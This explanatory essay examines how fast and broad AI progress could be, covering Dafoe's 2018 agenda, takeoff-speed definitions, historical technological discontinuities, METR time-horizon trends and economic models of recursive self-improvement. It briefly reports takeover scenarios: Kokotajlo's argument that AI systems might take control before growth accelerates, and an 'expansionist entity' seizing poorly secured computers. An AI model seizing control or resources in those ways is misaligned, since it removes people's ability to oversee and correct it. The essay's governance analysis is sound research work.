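# How rapid and broad AI progress could be: discontinuities and self-improvement

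## The question Dafoe asked in 2018

The pace of AI progress is a subject of AI governance, the field that studies how companies, governments and other institutions should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether the most consequential abilities of AI will arrive one at a time over decades, which would give societies time to adjust to each, or many together within years, months or even days. The statistician I. J. Good described a rapid arrival in the 1960s, and for decades the question was debated mostly by a small group of futurists, philosophers and economists. In 2018 Allan Dafoe put it first in a research programme.

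In 2018 Dafoe, who had previously studied the causes of war and peace, directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of about a dozen people at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described the group and its plans in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He wrote the group's research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), to orient researchers new to the field. It has three parts: the technical landscape (what AI could do, and when), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics would pursue their interests), and ideal governance (what they would build if they could cooperate). Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks and posed far more questions than he answered. By "transformative" AI he meant advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He deliberately set that threshold below the scale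 of the industrial revolution and above the reorganisation of a single industry.

Dafoe began the agenda's research questions with Section 1.1, "Rapid and Broad Progress?", where he asked whether to expect a "rapid broad (and local?) achievement of many transformative capabilities". He put this first because much of the work he proposed concerns the kinds of AI that might appear and their order, and that work would be largely wasted if most capabilities came online "at the same explosive moment". It includes studying whether AI that gives wise advice will come before AI that can win a cyberwar with its first strike, and whether a new capability will favour defenders or attackers.

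Dafoe also gives a political reason in his introduction, which is that gradual change is easier to anticipate and govern. He imagines a leading laboratory that expects a big push would bring it to superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering and perhaps AI research. The laboratory knows that breakthroughs are likely, but not which will come first or what several modest ones might do in combination. Few legislatures could pass a law for that situation in that time, and treaties usually take longer.

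The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a more extreme case, in which the whole transition takes minutes, hours or days and humanity's fate depends on what people prepared beforehand. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, quotes the passage and calls it slanted, because Bostrom wrote as if the resulting AI would be bad for people. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but a government with two days to act would still have too little time, even if the AI were benign. The research organisation Forethought later extended the worry to slower transitions and less dramatic decisions, such as what rights to give digital beings. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to settle such matters much faster than human institutions are designed to work.

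### Speed, breadth and locality

Dafoe's question combines speed, breadth and locality, which can vary independently. Speed is how quickly AI gets from one level of ability to a much higher one. Breadth is how many kinds of task improve together. Locality is whether the gains stay with one developer or country or spread across many.

Computer chess is an example of rapid progress limited to one task. In 2007, the strength of chess programs on one long-running rating list jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason across many domains.) AI Impacts, which collects historical evidence on AI forecasting questions, calls a jump of this kind a discontinuity and measures its size in years of past progress.

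Computing, by contrast, has become cheaper gradually. Dafoe cites work by Ray Kurzweil and William Nordhaus, who each traced a steady exponential improvement in computing performance for a given cost, starting in the first half of the twentieth century. The gains were broad and widely shared because cheap computing helps with almost anything a computer can do, and almost anyone can buy it.

Locality can also occur without speed or breadth. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe described a company whose customers supply data, which improves its service and attracts more customers. Such a company might hold a lasting monopoly in a single service even if AI techniques stopped improving. Progress could also be fast and broad without being local. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the word "foom" for a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. According to *New report*, an outline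 of his 2013 paper on the subject, he distinguished a "local" foom inside one project from a "global" one across the whole economy.

The AI of 2018 was least informative about how broad progress would be. Programs were vastly superhuman at some games and far below human level at others. Dafoe reports that many thinkers nonetheless found it plausible that most kinds of quick learning draw on a core faculty of general reasoning. If so, a machine with that faculty, even at the level of a four-year-old, could use its superhuman memory and processing speed to learn new subjects rapidly. Dafoe thought the idea of AGI mattered for strategy only to the extent that its abilities come as a bundle, the bundle has transformative effects, and it arrives early. He found the transformative effects plausible but was less sure that the abilities would arrive together or early. There might be several kinds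 of general reasoning, with machines superhuman at some and subhuman at others, and AGI might prove much harder to build than AI that excels at surveillance, hacking or even invention. Someone can therefore think AGI is possible and still expect the most important capabilities to arrive one by one.

### The mechanisms

Dafoe listed the ways in which rapid general progress could come about, "with some redundancy", as he admitted. In plain words, and with his numbering, they are:

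- 1a. Shared capability: many important tasks depend on one underlying ability, and achieving it opens all of them.
- 1b. Clusters: several powerful capabilities arrive close together because they help one another or depend on the same unsolved problem.
- 2a(i). Unjammed bottleneck: the one missing input suddenly becomes available.
- 2a(ii). Overhang: a stock of computing power, data or undiscovered algorithms lies unused until another advance unlocks it.
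- 2a(iii). Complementary clusters: progress in one domain of AI speeds up progress in others, and the help runs in both directions.
- 2b. Research bottleneck: an obstacle to AI research itself gives way.
- 3. Recursive self-improvement: AI gets good at the tasks of AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next.
- 4. Investment: spending on AI research and development rises radically.
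- 5. Cheap copying: a capability costs far more to develop than to run, so its owner can deploy it on a massive scale at once.

The second group has the most redundancy. Dafoe illustrates 2a(i) and 2b with the same example, a single large training dataset. He also treats bottlenecks and overhangs as two ways of describing the same situation, in which progress equals the smallest of its inputs, MIN(X, Y, Z).

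The entries differ more in what they would explain. Shared capabilities and clusters would mainly explain breadth, a surge of investment would explain speed, and cheap copying would explain how far an existing capability spreads once somebody has it. Recursive self-improvement is the only entry that inherently tends to continue. Dafoe describes it in a footnote as an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1", which means roughly that each round of improvement sets off a larger one. Very little in the list concerns locality. The clearest exception is a remark under overhang that an "expansionist entity" might seize large numbers of poorly secured computers. Otherwise, a reader could accept every mechanism and still have no view on whether one developer would pull away from the rest.

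### Two measures of takeoff

Writers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. They disagree about what makes a takeoff fast.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely but did not rule out a slow one.

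In a February 2018 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether takeoff is slow. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) The word "slow" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, about six times the rate of recent decades, and in Christiano's slow takeoff growth then speeds up further.

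The two measures can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in two years. That is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's measure, whatever else happens. By Christiano's, it is slow if weaker AI systems had already doubled world output over the preceding four years, and fast if those systems had barely affected the economy before output doubled within a single year. Christiano's test is whether the world gets warning, in the form of a visible economic speedup before the most extreme growth begins. Economic statistics can settle that after the fact, whereas people could argue for years about when AI reached human level.

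AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for past growth too fast to count as "slow" in Christiano's sense. The group took historical estimates of gross world product and checked, for each date, how long the latest doubling had taken and whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. It found two exceptions. World output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without any earlier doubling inside 24,000 years, but AI Impacts is less sure of this case because records for the period are sparse. Two such early cases, both based on rough reconstructions, are weak evidence of how likely a fast takeoff is. The results do help to calibrate the term "slow", because the industrial revolution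 is not among the exceptions, so an economic transformation of that kind can count as slow.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of that check, doubts that world output is the right thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that AI systems might take control before economic growth accelerates. If he is right, this could happen before Christiano's test produced a result, and a government that waited for the growth figures could act too late.

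### Who stood where

Dafoe cited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published Yudkowsky's work, for arguments that progress would be rapid and general. The central text, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), focuses on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The three sources are closer to one line of argument than to three. Goertzel compared Bostrom's book with Yudkowsky's writings and found that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared in those writings earlier or at about the same time.

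On the other side, Dafoe named Robin Hanson, Christiano, Katja Grace with AI Impacts, and Ben Goertzel. He added that scepticism is implicit in most mainstream views. He cited these people for arguments against "(spatially local)" rapid general progress, but they do not all object to the same thing.

Hanson, an economist, mainly disputed that growth would be local, meaning concentrated in a single project. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 and debated it live in 2011. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he found implausible. In it, a small team with a single AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in the system's architecture, and rapid growth follows. Hanson's objection to a single runaway project does not refute the separate claim that growth could speed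 up across the whole economy.

Christiano disagreed about the period before the strongest AI arrived, when he expected weaker AI to change the world a great deal. He was less confident of this than his place on the list suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) explains that she began collecting arguments about sudden jumps in AI progress because years of debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence seemed to be in private conversations. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but still considered the question open.

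Goertzel, an AGI researcher, doesn't fit well on the list of sceptics, because his views on speed were closer to Bostrom's than to Hanson's. He agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would probably be years rather than decades, and he expected it to be well under the 16 years that Kurzweil's forecasts implied. He mainly disputed the suggestion that such AI would probably wipe out humanity.

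Dafoe summed up the sceptical case: progress in AI, and in technology generally, tends to be gradual, piecemeal, uneven and spatially diffuse. "Gradual" addresses the part of his question about speed, "piecemeal" and "uneven" mostly the part about breadth, and "spatially diffuse" the part about locality. If the pattern continues, he wrote, some transformative capabilities should arrive far before others, which would make their order worth studying. He did not say which side he thought was right. The sceptics argue from the track record of earlier technologies, so their case depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies. The mechanisms on Dafoe's list are possible reasons why it might not resemble them.

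## Sudden jumps without self-improvement

Most of the mechanisms on Dafoe's list could operate even if AI never did any AI research. The simplest is the sudden end of a shortage.

### Bottlenecks and overhangs

Dafoe illustrated his MIN(X, Y, Z) formula with a case in which X starts at 0 and the other two inputs are 1, so raising X to 1 raises progress from 0 to 1. An example with larger numbers shows more of the logic. The inputs in this example are algorithms, computing power and data, each measured by how much progress it could support.

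| Situation | Algorithms | Computing power | Data | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Computing power doubles | 2 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Algorithms improve slightly | 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Algorithms leap ahead | 20 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Doubling the computing power does not increase progress, because algorithms are the scarcest input. Each added unit of algorithms raises progress by one unit until algorithms reach 6, when data becomes the scarcest input. Progress never rises faster than the scarcest input, so a sudden jump requires a sudden increase in that input. The overhang in the other inputs determines the size of the jump. In the last row, a breakthrough worth 18 units of algorithms raises progress by only 4, because data then becomes the limit.

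An overhang alone is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Dafoe mentioned idle computing power, digitised science textbooks and the internet as possible overhangs. None of them produces a jump if the algorithms that exploit them improve a little each year. Language model developers, for example, drew on the internet's text over several generations of models.

But the formula leaves out thresholds, which can turn steady improvement into a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but none could break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Similarly, if an AI system must complete every step of a job before anyone can use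 it, years of gradual improvement might affect the economy all at once.

MIN also assumes that one input cannot make up for a shortage of another, which is too strict for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expects that, after 2028, new internet data will not accumulate fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers partly avoid this shortage by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, which substitutes computing power for data. This may work less well in biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment. Data could therefore remain a bottleneck in some fields after the shortage has eased in others, making progress less broad.

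### One technique, many tasks

Dafoe's example of a shared capability was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. It had led to advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing, although each trained system still did one narrow job. He suggested that an advance in transfer learning, which applies what a system learned on one task to another, might bring progress in many areas.

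General-purpose language models largely support his view. A single model can write code, solve mathematical problems and translate, and a new version usually improves on many tests at once. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

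The gains extend to controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models attempt ten tasks by controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Controlling a simulated body is easier than controlling a real one, but it is still very different from writing text.

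But progress is uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of the freelance projects, and two other leading models score only about 21 per cent in Anthropic's table. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer.

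So one technique improves many abilities, but they start from very different levels. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes similar exponential trends in several domains but expects absolute levels to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. How broad progress feels will depend on how quickly the weaker abilities catch up.

### Money and copies

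Spending on AI was already rising steeply when Dafoe wrote. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used for leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for five years, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years, so most of the increase must have come from larger budgets. Chan and colleagues write that by 2026 leading AI companies were investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

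The Manhattan Project is also the best example of a surge of money preceding a jump. Grace puts its cost at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But money was only part of the cause, because physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. AI companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres, which take years to build. Such spending can speed up progress or keep it going, but a jump as large as the nuclear one would probably need a discovery as well.

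Copying can act much faster. A developer pays the cost of training a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. In their supplement, Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this could provide if AI reached the level of an expert AI researcher. They start from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, that OpenAI alone could generate in a day. They divide it by the number that models produced, on average, in test runs lasting up to eight hours:

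10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the estimate of tokens needed is off by a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and that all of the available computing power would go to research rather than customers. Twenty million copies would also achieve less than 20 million people, because many would duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. But even if each copy did only a hundredth of a human researcher's work, the low end of the range would equal 20,000 researchers. The estimate doesn't show whether this workforce would appear suddenly or follow a slightly less capable one that had already been at work for some time.

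### Does a slightly worse system come first?

In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argues for gradual progress on the grounds that a slightly worse system usually comes first. A somewhat worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it and use it first. On this view, large numbers of AI systems that do research at a nearly expert level would come before expert ones and would already have changed the world.

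Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and share much of their structure, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet chimpanzees have built nothing close to a human civilisation. If modest changes to a brain could make that much difference, modest changes to an AI system might too.

Christiano answered that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. AI companies, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step. This is a good answer for abilities that companies measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that emerge as a by-product of other training.

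In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. They chose whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave it about an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that their AI had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

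Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but this is modest evidence because it concerns one event, to which he gave about twice the probability Christiano did. If the forecasts reflected their wider views, someone undecided between them should now favour Yudkowsky by roughly two to one. The way AI reached gold also fits Christiano's argument, because a slightly worse system came a year earlier. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points, one short of gold, and took days over some of the problems.

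### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators, to see how often technologies jump. For each new data point, researchers calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today represents 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if the previous trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

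Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, among them the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate sample of 50 technologies and estimates that about four of them, or 8 per cent, had jumps, a figure its author thinks may still be too high.

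Grace found that trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, while all other trends averaged 0.7. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. Jumps were less common in measures closer to a technology's main purpose, and general ability is probably such a measure for AI.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, computer chess and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, contained a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, a neural network, won the image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning. Only two years of earlier results exist for that contest, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that Dafoe's own example of a shared capability spread to many tasks without a large jump on one of the first.

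Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI progress may matter mainly because faster progress is likely to follow.

### The recent trend in AI

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which each agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the doubling time of this horizon has fallen. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024.

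The change soon made forecasts inaccurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in early 2026, notes that the older rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Part of the speed-up may come from the test itself. Changing the tasks and models shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. As models become able to do most of the tasks, the results also depend more on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per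 cent but affected older models less.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But the pace did not drop afterwards. METR gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February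 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which means the horizon doubled in a little under four months. Both estimates have wide error margins, but the similar difficulty of the shorter tasks cannot explain a gain made after models had passed them.

A faster trend also makes progress broader. Suppose the horizon in some field is a hundredth of the horizon in software and doubles at the same rate. It needs between six and seven doublings to reach software's current level. That takes about 3.6 years if each doubling takes 196 days, but only 1.6 years if each takes 89. Abilities in different fields then arrive closer together, without a jump in any of them. The rates may differ for work that depends on judgement, where models were weakest in METR's latest tests.

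The clearest candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much the trend steepened, which range from 1.86 times, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, to 4.28 times, if it began with Claude Opus 4.6 two months before Mythos Preview. At the higher estimate, those two months brought as much progress as 8.6 months at the old rate. Using scores read off Anthropic's graph, the essay finds a gain of about eight points, which would previously have taken about six months.

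Even the smaller estimate may be too large for comparisons with other companies. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, and the company may have optimised for these more than for public tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam used an AI model to convert the score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though the essay points to possible errors in his conversion. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line.

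Mythos Preview came perhaps four to seven months early. That is hardly a jump by the standards of AI Impacts, which excluded anything under ten years from its study. But that threshold suits ships and bridges better than AI, because half a year of ordinary progress now brings large changes in what models can do. A six-month surprise could matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

Later models sustained part of the speedup. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That is close to April's low estimate and far from the high one. The November estimate is better evidence because it uses more models than were available in April, but it covers only one company's index and leaves the cause uncertain. The pattern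 resembles the one Grace noticed, in which a modest jump is part of a lasting change in the growth rate.

### Who gets the gains

These trends track the best models and do not measure how far ahead their makers are. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that even very rapid improvement need not happen inside one machine. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that is competent at everything. Automating these tasks one by one could speed up the whole technology without any single self-improving agent. This argument is about how the work is organised, so one company could still own all the tools. Drexler considered his model compatible with both strong and weak centralisation.

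So far the gains have spread quickly. Two companies reached the Olympiad gold standard in the same month. In a May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, Edwards and Emberson found that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. The real gap may be wider, because developers can use their strongest systems before outsiders get access. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public.

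The gap in ability that a four-month lag represents depends on the pace of progress. At the recent rate, it is about one doubling of the time horizon. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, followers would be behind by more than three years of progress at the recent rate.

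## When AI that improves AI would accelerate

I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly assumed the process repeats, with each machine designing the next.

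Even if AI self-improvement repeats, an intelligence explosion need not follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. No machine in the series is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

Gains shrink like this when ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more research labour. AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. One example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is removing duplicated text from training data, which helps only once. Progress accelerates only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

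Dafoe's footnote about an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1" can describe either steady growth or acceleration, depending on what the parameter multiplies. In the simplest autoregressive process, each value equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed parameter. Suppose the parameter is 1.1 and ability starts at 100. If the parameter applies to the level of ability, ability rises to 110, then 121, then 133. The gains get larger, but this is ordinary exponential growth at a steady 10 per cent a round. If the parameter applies to the growth rate, growth accelerates from 10 per cent in the first round to 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. After ten rounds, ability reaches 436, compared with 259 under steady growth.

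### The returns to research effort

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power a given level of AI ability requires. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, and E is the amount of research labour. Lambda (λ) measures the returns to that labour. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

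growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research instead, halving the computing power each system needs doubles the number that can run on the same chips, so research labour is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

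Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate of how fast software improvements make training more efficient. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks.

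The timing is less certain than the calculation suggests. The values of λ and β are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because large teams duplicate work. Ho and Whitfill also call such a high λ unrealistic, but they hope the data can determine the ratio r even if not λ and β separately. The speed of the acceleration, however, depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

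Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised in the equation for dA/dt once AI does all the research. Its threshold is also 1, and in Chan and colleagues' example it also happens to equal 1.39. Halving both λ and β would lower Ord's r to about 1.2 but leave the ratio unchanged.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above the threshold of 1. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1.

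Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another, such as residual connections, a design used in language models that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also considered OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, their figures imply that research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year and efficiency by about 1.1, which puts r just below 1. But OpenAI also benefits from academic research, whose resources have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

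A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress these estimates credit to researchers may have depended on that growth. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and small gains when they don't. If computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this concern by suggesting that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to keep scaling up, and that they might look for different ones if computing power were fixed.

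The standard model also treats better AI as if it were more AI. But Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would probably have achieved little. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than the gains from paying people.

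Tadepalli deals with this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do remain a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks. Each therefore has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The model doesn't require full automation, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

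He estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of draws. The outcome depended most on how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The 49 per cent is probably too high as a forecast, because the model assumes that researchers never run short of computing power for experiments.

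### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and millions of automated researchers would have to share whatever their company owns. How much this would limit them depends on whether more thought can replace more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

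In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards computing power, the two are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

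Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that experiments may have to grow along with models for their results to hold for the biggest ones. They counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could afford, instead of measuring its raw computing power. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

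Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case with an elasticity of 1. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for a third, so r would have to be three times as high to produce acceleration.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration | Do central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 | Yes |
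| Exactly 1, with labour's share at one-third | r above 3 | No |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve | No value of r is enough |

Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Even with an elasticity below 1, automation could speed up research for a while before the shortage of experiments limited it.

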